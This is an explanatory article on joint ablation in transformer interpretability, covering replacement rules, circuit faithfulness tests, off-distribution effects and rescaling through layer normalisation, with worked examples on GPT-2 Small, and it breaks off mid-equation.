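# Ablating many network components at once: off-distribution effects and how to correct for them

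## What does it mean to ablate many components at once, and why is it done?

In an ablation experiment, a researcher runs a trained neural network on some input, overwrites the output of one part before later parts use it, and compares the network's final output with that of an untouched run. If the final output gets worse, the part was presumably doing something useful. A joint ablation, also called a joint knockout, overwrites the outputs of many parts in the same run, sometimes nearly the whole network.

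The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Many of the classic experiments use GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers understand its internals unusually well.

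### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that the rest of the network works on. The network has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head computes a weight for each position up to the current one and carries information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. An MLP block is a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. The components in an ablation study are usually heads and MLP blocks, but they can also be single neurons.

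The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes heads and MLP blocks as reading from the stream and writing to it by addition, and the vocabulary has stuck. With $r$ for the stream, one layer does

$$r \leftarrow r + \sum_{j=1}^{12} h_j(r), \qquad r \leftarrow r + m(r),$$

where $h_j$ is the output of head $j$ and $m$ that of the MLP block. After the last layer the network converts the stream into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since every write is an addition, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. That is why an experimenter can take one term out and put another in.

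A component never reads the raw stream, however. Layer normalisation, which *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced, comes first. It takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the vector's own entries and, in the form that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives, outputs

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_j ,$$

with $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ learned in training. The component that reads the result gets a vector of standard size, however large or small the stream was. This matters for ablation because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream. If a researcher overwrites enough components to halve $\sigma$, every surviving contribution reaches the next component at twice its usual strength, though nobody touched it.

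### Overwriting an activation in mid-run

An activation is the value that a component outputs on a particular input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual way to replace one. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". When the second run reaches the chosen component, such as an MLP block, the researcher replaces its output with the saved one. The rest of the model then runs normally with the altered value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the block carried information about which landmark the sentence names.

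Let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, $A(x)$ the activation of component $A$, and $\mathcal{M}_A(x,a)$ the output when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$. A joint ablation fixes the activations of a whole set $S$ of components, and the model recomputes everything outside $S$ from the altered residual stream. A late head outside $S$ therefore responds to the loss of an early head in $S$, and the measured output includes the effect of that response. If the late head is also in $S$, it cannot respond because its activation is fixed.

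### Four replacement rules and one head

The most studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Three heads in the later layers, called Name Mover heads, carry out the last step. They attend to the name that occurs once and write it into the residual stream at the final position, which raises that name's logit.

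When a researcher ablates one Name Mover head on the store prompt, the replacement rule determines what takes the place of the head's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives formulas for the four standard rules and adds a fifth, optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that harms the model's performance least. In these formulas, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of reference inputs, $X'$ is an input drawn from it, and $\pi(x)$ is a rewritten version of $x$.

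| Replacement rule | Value put in place of $A(x)$ | What the Name Mover head then writes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing at all |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim\mathcal{D}}[A(X')]$ | A blend of many names that favours none of them |
| Resample | $A(X')$, with $X'\sim\mathcal{D}$ drawn independently of $x$ | The name from some other prompt, e.g. "Susan" |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | What it wrote on the same sentence with other names |

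Zero ablation is easy to run because it needs no other input. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head's output has a nonzero average, later components may rely on that average as a constant offset, and zeroing the head removes the offset along with the name. They also found the results noisy in practice. Zero ablation is still used, however. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, offers it for cases where no contrasting pair of prompts exists, with a warning in its documentation that the method is off-distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the network into states that ordinary inputs do not produce.

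Mean ablation leaves the constant offset in place. The head's average output over IOI prompts no longer favours "Mary", but it can still signal that some name should come next. Resample ablation takes the activation from a randomly drawn donor prompt, so the head writes a specific but wrong name.

In counterfactual ablation, the donor is a rewritten version of the prompt. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the same template, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and call the results ABC prompts. These prompts are still grammatical, but no name repeats, so there is no longer a single right answer. Each task needs its own suitable rewrite, and Li and Janson point out that finding one may be hard or impossible for some tasks. They also note that the inserted value still depends on $x$ (it comes from the same template, for instance) and can leak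 information about it. They therefore class counterfactual ablation as partial, and zero, mean and resample ablation as total. Wang and colleagues' knockouts combine mean and counterfactual ablation by inserting the head's mean over ABC prompts.

The literature does not use these names consistently. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" to mean swapping in activations from a matched, corrupted prompt, which is counterfactual ablation in the table. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the term the same way.

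Mean and resample ablation are defined only relative to a reference set $\mathcal{D}$, so a description of either experiment is incomplete unless it names the set. Miller and colleagues explain that both methods delete only the information that varies across the set and preserve whatever is constant in it. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over IOI prompts keeps the signal that a name has occurred twice, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts for their means for this reason. They also averaged within one template at a time, because the tenth token may be a verb in one template and a noun in another. A head's mean over ordinary web text would probably lose even the information that a name should come next.

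The choice of rewrite works the same way for counterfactual ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda list several rewrites of an IOI sentence, and the same reasoning applies to the store prompt. A donor that begins with "John and Mary" and repeats Mary changes the indirect object's name but keeps it in first place, so the swap exposes components that track the name and misses those that track only its position. A donor that keeps the order "Mary and John" and repeats Mary changes both name and position. An ABC donor changes all the names and removes the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing all the names when the aim is to find or confirm every relevant component.

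### Ablating a connection

When an experimenter overwrites a head's output, every later component sees the change. A finer experiment changes it for one reader only. The input to a later component $B$, before layer normalisation, is a sum,

$$r_B = e + \sum_{A \text{ before } B} A(x),$$

with $e$ the token's starting vector, and each term in the sum counts as a connection, or edge, from $A$ to $B$. To ablate that edge with the value $a$, the experimenter feeds $B$ the input $r_B - A(x) + a$ and leaves all other inputs alone. Miller and colleagues call the coarser operation node ablation and the finer one edge ablation. If every edge out of a component gets the same replacement value, the two coincide. One can go further and ablate single paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

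Edges far outnumber components. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a graph with about 32,000 edges, which counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The number of edges depends on the network's layout, so a model with more parameters can have fewer edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports some 81,000 edges for Pythia-410m and 10,000 for the larger Pythia-1b, which has fewer layers and heads.

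### Measuring the damage

The usual score on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small averages 3.56, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure, partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer. By design, it doesn't change when both logits rise or fall by the same amount.

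The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole output. With $P$ for the intact model's probabilities and $Q$ for those of the ablated model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

summed over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows with any deviation, helpful or harmful.

Li and Janson define a more general quantity, the ablation loss gap:

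$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus A}(X),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus A}$ is the model with $A$ ablated and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss function that is zero when the two outputs match. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, $\Delta$ is simply its average over inputs. The yardstick is the intact model's own prediction, and the correct answer plays no part. An ablated model that reproduces the original's mistakes therefore scores well, as it should when the aim is to explain the original.

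The logit difference can hide how much an ablation damages a model. Suppose that on one prompt GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, its average, with a logit difference of 3.56 between "Mary" and "John". If an ablation removes only the knowledge of which name is right, so that each name gets 25% and no other probability changes, the logit difference falls to 0 and the KL divergence is about 0.29. If another ablation damages the model so badly that it gives all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the logit difference is also 0, but the KL divergence is at least 4.6. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this weakness of the logit difference and advise looking at the individual logits too.

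### Two reasons to ablate many components together

Researchers sometimes ablate a group of components together to test whether the network needs the group. If either of two heads is enough to produce the output, removing one changes little, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they knocked out all three Name Mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, had taken over. This compensation by later components is called self-repair, and knocking out the Name Movers without the backups will understate the Name Movers' normal role.

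The other use is to test a circuit, a small set of components or edges that researchers claim carries out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. The degree to which it does is the circuit's faithfulness. The ablated set is usually very large. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the 144 heads, and only at certain token positions, which amounts to 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. They ablated the rest of the heads and left the MLP blocks intact. Conmy and colleagues studied a task called Greater-Than, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, so they tested that circuit with substituted values on 99.8% of the connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit.

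In both uses, the damage has two possible causes, and the score alone does not separate them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well on IOI after they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but could not do the task after they knocked out all eleven later blocks. Those blocks may jointly supply something the task needs. Alternatively, replacing all eleven at once may have left the residual stream in a state that no ordinary text produces, and the remaining heads may have failed because they were not trained on such states. Li and Janson call the loss of needed information "deletion" and the harm from inserted values "spoofing". A replacement can make the input look like a different one, or it can contradict what the intact components still carry, as when a resampled head inserts "Susan" into a sentence about Mary and John. A researcher who attributes the whole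 drop to deletion may overestimate how much the ablated components contribute to the task.

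## In what sense is an ablated network off-distribution, and when does it matter?

A residual stream that no ordinary text produces can be unusual in two senses, and descriptions of ablation experiments are often ambiguous between them. In the marginal sense, the component outputs nothing like the replaced value on real inputs. In the joint sense, each value is ordinary on its own but the combination never occurs.

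Zero and mean ablation can both be off-distribution in the marginal sense. A Name Mover head that writes some name on every IOI prompt never outputs zero. It may never output its own average either, since a blend of "Mary", "Susan" and a hundred other names differs from each of them. Resample ablation avoids this problem because the head really did produce the inserted value on the donor prompt. But the network can still be off-distribution in the joint sense. If the resampled head writes "Susan" while the intact components carry "Mary" and "John", no IOI prompt produces that combination, because each prompt has only two names.

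Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a toy example in which the combination does all the damage. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4 ,$$

and the network's decision depends only on the sign of $y$. On every natural input $h_1 = h_2$, so the two cancel and have no influence. Take two natural inputs with activations $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(3,3,-1,-1)$, for which $y$ is $1$ and $-1$. If a researcher resamples $h_2$ in the first from the second, the activations become $(1,3,1,1)$, $y$ drops to $-1$ and the decision flips. The value 3 is perfectly ordinary for $h_2$, yet the researcher would conclude that $h_2$ drives the decision, which it never does on natural inputs. Resampling $h_1$ and $h_2$ together from the same donor gives $(3,3,1,1)$ and leaves $y$ at 1, so here the larger ablation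 is the harmless one. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but the example shows that a check on each value separately can miss the whole problem.

### When swapping values leaves the natural set

The same paper has a geometric argument that the joint problem is close to unavoidable. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates and its natural values fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ both lie on the rim. Copy the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ into $(0,r)$, and the result is $(r,r)$, whose distance from the centre is

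$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2 ,$$

about 41% beyond the edge of the disc. Each coordinate is still within the range it covers naturally.

Grant and colleagues then ask which sets have no such pairs of points. They call a set $\mathcal{S}$ of vectors patch-closed if copying any coordinates from one member into another always gives a member. With $I_i$ for the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes somewhere in $\mathcal{S}$, their theorem is

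$$\mathcal{S}\text{ is patch-closed} \iff \mathcal{S}=I_1\times I_2\times\dots\times I_d .$$

In words, every combination of individually possible values must itself be possible. The right-to-left direction is immediate. For the other direction, let $(t_1,\dots,t_d)$ be any combination of individually possible values, so that for each coordinate $i$, some member of $\mathcal{S}$ has the value $t_i$ there. We start from a member that has $t_1$, copy in $t_2$ from a member that has it, then $t_3$, and so on. Patch-closure keeps every intermediate vector in $\mathcal{S}$, so $(t_1,\dots,t_d)$ is in $\mathcal{S}$ too.

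If $\mathcal{S}$ is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), each $I_i$ is an interval, so $\mathcal{S}$ is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are therefore not patch-closed. The paper sometimes omits the convexity condition, but the result requires it. For example, the set of four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$ is patch-closed but is not a box.

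The proof also holds if each coordinate is the whole output vector of an attention head rather than a single number. Resampling a subset of heads is then safe in the joint sense only if whatever one head writes on some prompt can occur alongside whatever the other heads write together on any other prompt. The Name Movers violate this condition because they mostly write the same name on a given prompt. The theorem also covers only which combinations are possible, but independent resampling would reproduce their natural frequencies only if the original activations were statistically independent.

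### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move activations in practice. None of the three is an ablation in the strict sense, but all of them overwrite part of the residual stream:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They repeated an experiment on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
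- A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They replaced 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation vector after which a chosen variable lies along a few axes, and then swaps those coordinates between two runs. They compared 1,000 intervened vectors with natural ones.

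Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one has to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(\mathcal{H},\hat{\mathcal{H}})=\min_{\gamma}\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-\hat h_j\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ holds $N$ natural vectors, $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$ holds the intervened ones, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of point $i$ that goes to point $j$. Two samples of natural vectors also differ somewhat, so the team subtracted a baseline, which was the distance from $\mathcal{H}$ to a matched set containing the natural vector that each intervened vector was supposed to imitate. All three methods produced divergence beyond this baseline, including in cases where the intervention changed the model's answer as intended with high accuracy. The team notes that this alone doesn't invalidate anyone's results. The findings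 are also weak evidence about joint ablation, because each intervention changed the stream at one layer and not the outputs of a growing set of components.

Some researchers now publish a similar check with their experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3, the residual stream had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original value and a length between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. It compares both figures with the natural spread across 3,000 trials. As a control, the paper applies the same interventions one token later. These moved the stream about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, which makes generic disruption an unlikely explanation. However, both figures describe only the altered vector, so they cannot show whether it fits with the activations at other positions.

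### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$, the product doesn't change, however large $v$ is. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. Changes from one negative value to another just before a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, are also harmless.

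They also describe a harmless case of the joint kind. Suppose two parts of an activation rise and fall together, and the next layer uses only the sign of one of them. Replacing that part's value with a lower one of the same sign creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change.

Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, if it switches on a hidden pathway: a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in the given context but affects behaviour under the intervention. Their worked example has three ReLU units,

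$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

and the network chooses class A whenever $u_1+u_2+u_3>0$. The natural vectors of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, those of class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, and $u_3$ is zero on all four. The mean difference between the classes is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding it to the first class-B vector gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, for which $u_1$ and $u_2$ stay at zero and $u_3$ is 0.5. The network duly switches to class A, and the researcher's hypothesis about the mean difference looks confirmed, but the switch went entirely through a unit that class A never uses.

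To test whether divergence caused the effect, Grant and colleagues project the altered vector onto the nearest mixture of natural class-A vectors. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation. But the test doesn't isolate divergence. The nearest mixture, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, is halfway between the two class-A vectors and itself scores zero. The other class-B vector, once shifted, reaches class A through $u_1$, which class A does use, and the projection removes that success too.

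Hidden pathways can also cause changes that go unnoticed during the experiment. Grant and colleagues extend the toy network with a third class, C, and a number $c$ that represents the context. After the intervention, the network still chooses class A while $c$ is below 0.75, but switches to C above that. On natural activations, it never chooses C when $c$ is below 1. A researcher who tests only values of $c$ below 0.75 will wrongly conclude that the intervention has no side effects.

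Whether a given divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the slides for their ICLR 2026 talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish claims about "a computational pathway that does X" from claims about "the computational pathway that does X". The ReLU example shows that $u_3$ can produce class A, which supports only the first kind of claim. In the matrix example, which also appears in the slides, adding $v=(1,1)$ to the activation leaves the output of a row $(1,-1)$ unchanged but changes both of the products that sum to it. This divergence is harmless for a claim about the output but pernicious for a claim about the individual products.

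Circuit researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that these components are the ones the network normally uses. *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in interpretability, lists "pathway exclusivity" as one of the assumptions behind activation patching. This is the assumption that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits.

### Does distance reveal the pernicious cases?

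In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen can switch them off, so they know whether each intervention's success depended on one.

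Liu and Chen then asked whether distance from the natural activations identifies the wrong-mechanism successes. They used prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model should continue with "he". Two standard distance measures ranked a wrong-mechanism success as farther from natural activations than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway, compared with 50% for random guessing. The wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the model's output, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

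One type of planted pathway is off-distribution only in the joint sense. It spreads its influence over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within the range it covers on the benchmark prompts, so only the combination is unnatural. Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the model with every downstream neuron clamped to its natural range and measures how much of the decision disappears. For pathways that push individual neurons out of range, it ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. For the in-range pathways, it did so only 39% to 70% of the time on the three larger models. A variant that also moves the downstream activations towards nearby natural combinations did better on some models and tasks but was still at chance on others.

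It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a subject–verb agreement task. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the main directions of natural variation, about 30% of its successes looked suspicious, though they could not confirm this without planted pathways. The low rate for standard interventions suggests that they rarely depend on neurons leaving their range, but it is not evidence about unnatural combinations, because the same test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes through out-of-range neurons and at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways.

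### Li and Janson's objection

Li and Janson doubt that "out-of-distribution" is a useful label for internal ablations. The concern about going off-distribution comes from older work on input features, where a researcher who deletes a pixel, for example, risks measuring the model's response to an impossible image. One remedy in that setting is to draw a replacement pixel from its distribution given the surrounding pixels, so that the image stays plausible.

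They argue that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. If so, practically every change to a single neuron creates a combination of activations with near-zero natural probability, and the label "off-distribution" applies to too many interventions to distinguish between them. They offer this as a general observation, without measurements. If it holds, a perfectly natural ablation would delete almost nothing, because drawing a component's activation from its distribution given all the others would return almost the original value. To remove the information a component carries about the input, an experimenter has to make its activation inconsistent with the others.

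They instead sort the harm from a replacement into deletion and two forms of spoofing: making the input look like a different one, and contradicting the intact components. A contradiction can lead the model to treat $x$ unlike any training input, which makes later activations incoherent.

This criterion is more lenient than requiring activations to stay in-distribution, because a replacement that later layers process just like the original causes no spoofing, even if the combination of activations is unnatural. It is also stricter, because a natural state can still be the wrong one.

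Li and Janson illustrate the strict part with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on component $A$ to tell them apart. It outputs $(1,0)$ on $x$ and $(0,1)$ on $x'$. If an ablation removes the information in $A$ and the model responds sensibly, it should hedge with $(0.5,0.5)$. The KL divergence from the intact model is then

$$1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{0.5}=\ln 2\approx0.69 .$$

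(The paper prints $\log 0.5$, which has the wrong sign.) If the experimenter inserts $A(x')$ during a run on $x$, the model gives the correct label a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. A gap remains even if the intact model gives its preferred label a probability of 99%. The loss from hedging is then about 0.64, and the loss from the wrong insertion is about 4.5. In both versions the component carries exactly one piece of information, and the measured loss from removing it depends on whether the replacement is neutral or false.

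### Where each vocabulary fails

That classifier's output depends only on $A$, and $A(x')$ is a value that $A$ naturally takes. As far as the decision is concerned, the network is in exactly the state that $x'$ would produce. No distance measure would detect anything abnormal in that state, yet the ablation loss gap $\Delta$ is infinite, so divergence is the wrong concept for this case.

Deletion and spoofing don't cover the ReLU example, because Li and Janson define both as ways a replacement makes performance worse. In that example the intervention produced the answer the researcher hoped for, so there is no loss to divide between them. Similarly, if ablating the rest of the network in a circuit test activates a dormant route to the right answer, $\Delta$ is small and the circuit looks faithful. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation might elicit mechanisms the model did not previously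 use for the task, but they think this unlikely for a complex task, since keeping spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Liu and Chen's results don't settle whether that is right, because their test can hardly detect pathways made of in-range combinations.

When many components are ablated, the two vocabularies are most useful at opposite ends of the divergence score. Suppose we ablate every head and MLP block in GPT-2 Small on the store prompt, using values from one donor with the same template and the names "Susan" and "Tom". Both prompts end in "to" at the same position, so the final residual stream is identical to the donor's. Divergence at that point is zero, and the model answers "Susan". If each component has a separate donor, the stream receives a mix of names from more than a hundred prompts and may not resemble any natural state. A distance measure clearly distinguishes the two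 experiments. But in both cases $\Delta$ measures more than the effect of losing the original information, because the replacements also add misleading information, either from one other prompt or from many conflicting ones.

Deletion and spoofing are therefore the better concepts for explaining why a large knockout does a lot of damage. Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove all the information the ablated set carries about the input, so if they give different values of $\Delta$ for the same set, the difference must come from spoofing. This test doesn't require defining a natural distribution. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence that spoofing is absent, because two methods may spoof to the same extent.

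When ablating many components does little damage, the open question is whether the remaining components still compute the answer in their usual way or through hidden pathways. Checking activations one at a time won't answer this, because even 128 neurons form 8,128 pairs, and a pair can take an unusual combination of values while each neuron stays within its normal range.

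## Why can the disturbance grow as more components are ablated?

Ablating twenty heads can push a network more or less than twenty times as far from its usual internal states as ablating one, and in some cases the larger ablation disturbs it less than the smaller one. The size of the disturbance depends on whether the ablated components supplied a constant offset, whether they normally agree with one another, and what later layers do with a disturbed stream. The effects of offsets and agreement are easiest to follow in constructed examples, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a real model.

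### Lost offsets and rescaling

In the first constructed example, twenty heads each write 0.5 along one direction of the residual stream, whatever the input. The rest of the network writes 10 along the same direction, so the total is 20. One more component, which the researcher leaves intact, writes a signal of 2 at right angles to that direction. Later components read the stream after a division by its length. (Real layer normalisation works in nearly the same way, because its divisor $\sigma$ is proportional to the stream's length once the mean is subtracted.) When the researcher zero-ablates $m$ of the heads, the signal that later components receive is

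$$s(m)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{(20-0.5m)^2+2^2}} .$$

The intact network gives $s(0)\approx0.0995$. Zeroing one head raises the signal by about 2.5%, zeroing ten raises it by 33%, and zeroing all twenty raises it by 97%, compared with 51% if every removal had added as much as the first. Later removals have a larger effect because each takes the same 0.5 out of a stream that is already shorter. The first removal raises the signal by 2.5%, while the last raises it by 4.8% relative to its value just before that removal.

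The missing offset is barely visible after normalisation. The normalised stream's component along the shared direction falls only from 0.995 to 0.981, although half of what the network wrote there is gone. A researcher who measured only this direction, because the ablated heads write along it, would see little change and would miss that the intact signal has nearly doubled.

This happens because the shared direction makes up nearly all of the stream's length. If the stream were much longer in other directions, ablation would hardly change its length, and later components would only lose the offset. Suppose a neuron fires only when the offset exceeds 8, and the twenty heads each contribute 0.5 to a total offset of 10. The neuron still fires after three heads are ablated but stops after the fourth. Ablating any one head alone would therefore have no effect on the neuron.

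Mean ablation changes nothing in this example, since each head always writes its own average. The outputs of real heads vary with the input, and for these heads mean ablation has a smaller advantage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models and measured how the length of the residual stream changed. Zero-ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the stream by around 5%. For another head in that layer, they ran the model on a million tokens of its training text and kept the 2% of tokens where the head most increased the logit of the correct next token. The final normalisation factor shrank on 100% of those tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation.

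Nothing but the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head in this model, because its attention heads and MLP blocks run side by side. The effect on the logits therefore has an exact form. With $S$ for the normalisation factor before the ablation, $S'$ for the factor after it, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change in what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE} .$$

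The first term amplifies the logit differences produced by the rest of the network. Rushing and Nanda point out that even a ratio of 1.02 matters, because it widens a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2. The ratio of 1.97 in the constructed example would widen the same gap by 9.7, making the model far more confident without any new information. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

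Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the recovery they saw after ablations was purposeful. They now attribute part of it to rescaling, which by their rough estimate makes up for about 30% of what an ablated head contributed, though they warn against reading the figure as precise. The change in scale also differs between heads. Zero ablation had an extreme effect on the scale for one last-layer head of GPT-2 Small, while for another all three ablation rules had about the same effect.

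These measurements are all on single heads, so they show that the rescaling is real but not how it builds up as many heads are ablated. The effects of ablating the twenty constructed heads compound so strongly because those heads all write in the same direction. Ablating heads that write in unrelated directions would shorten the stream by less in total.

### Broken agreement

In the second constructed example, sixteen components carry the same piece of information. They all write +1 on the same half of inputs and −1 on the other half. A later component reads their sum, which was always +16 or −16 in training.

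Now a researcher resamples every copy, with a separate donor for each. The sum has a value seen in training only if all the donors happen to have the same sign. For a network with $k$ copies, all of them redrawn, the probability is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^k=2^{1-k},$$

which is one half for two copies and 1 in 32,768 for sixteen. If some copies stay intact, the redrawn ones must match them, and the probability is $2^{-k}$ for $k$ redrawn copies.

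With one donor for the whole set, the sum stays the same if the donor has the same sign as the original input. If the donor has the opposite sign and the original sum was +16, replacing $k$ copies changes the sum to $16-2k$.

| Copies replaced, out of 16 | Sum with one opposite-sign donor | Average sum with separate donors | Chance that separate donors give ±16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 1 in 2 |
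| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 12 | −8 | 4 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 16 | −16 | 0 | 1 in 32,768 |

With a single donor, the conflict is worst when half the copies have been replaced and vanishes when all of them have. The sum is then −16, which is an ordinary state, but it belongs to the other input, so the answer will be wrong. With separate donors, the sum does not return to an ordinary state. After all sixteen replacements, it lies on average about 13 away from the nearer of its two training values. Mean ablation gives exactly the numbers in the third column, because the average of each copy is zero. It was harmless for the twenty constant heads, but it is disruptive for these sixteen variable ones because it ends at a sum of 0, halfway between the two values the later component met in training.

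The disturbance therefore need not rise steadily with the size of the ablated set. The disturbance from ablating half of a group isn't a lower bound for the whole group, and a small disturbance from ablating the whole group doesn't show that its halves can be ablated safely. The effect on the output also depends on how the later component uses the sum. If it used only the sign, the single-donor ablation would have no effect with up to seven copies and would flip the output with nine or more.

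Breaking the agreement between components also affects the rescaling, because it changes the length of the stream. Sixteen copies of the same ±1 value sum to ±16, which adds $16^2=256$ to the stream's squared length. Sixteen independent values of ±1 add only 16 on average, and replacing each value with its mean of zero adds nothing. Resampling can therefore shorten the stream even though every component still writes a value of normal size.

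That would explain the order of Rushing and Nanda's percentages, since zero ablation removes the most from a head's output and resample ablation removes only its alignment with the other components' outputs. Their own explanation is similar. The outputs of components that support the correct token tend to point in the same direction, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore its length.

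### Passage through later layers

The components that the researcher leaves intact now read a disturbed stream, and what they write is disturbed in turn. Write $r_\ell$ for the stream that enters layer $\ell$ in the intact run and $\delta_\ell$ for its difference from the stream in the ablated run. Let $f_\ell$ be the total output of the layer's intact components, and $a_\ell$ the difference between the inserted values and what the ablated components wrote in the intact run. If we treat each layer as a single step,

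$$\delta_{\ell+1}=\delta_\ell+\big[f_\ell(r_\ell+\delta_\ell)-f_\ell(r_\ell)\big]+a_\ell .$$

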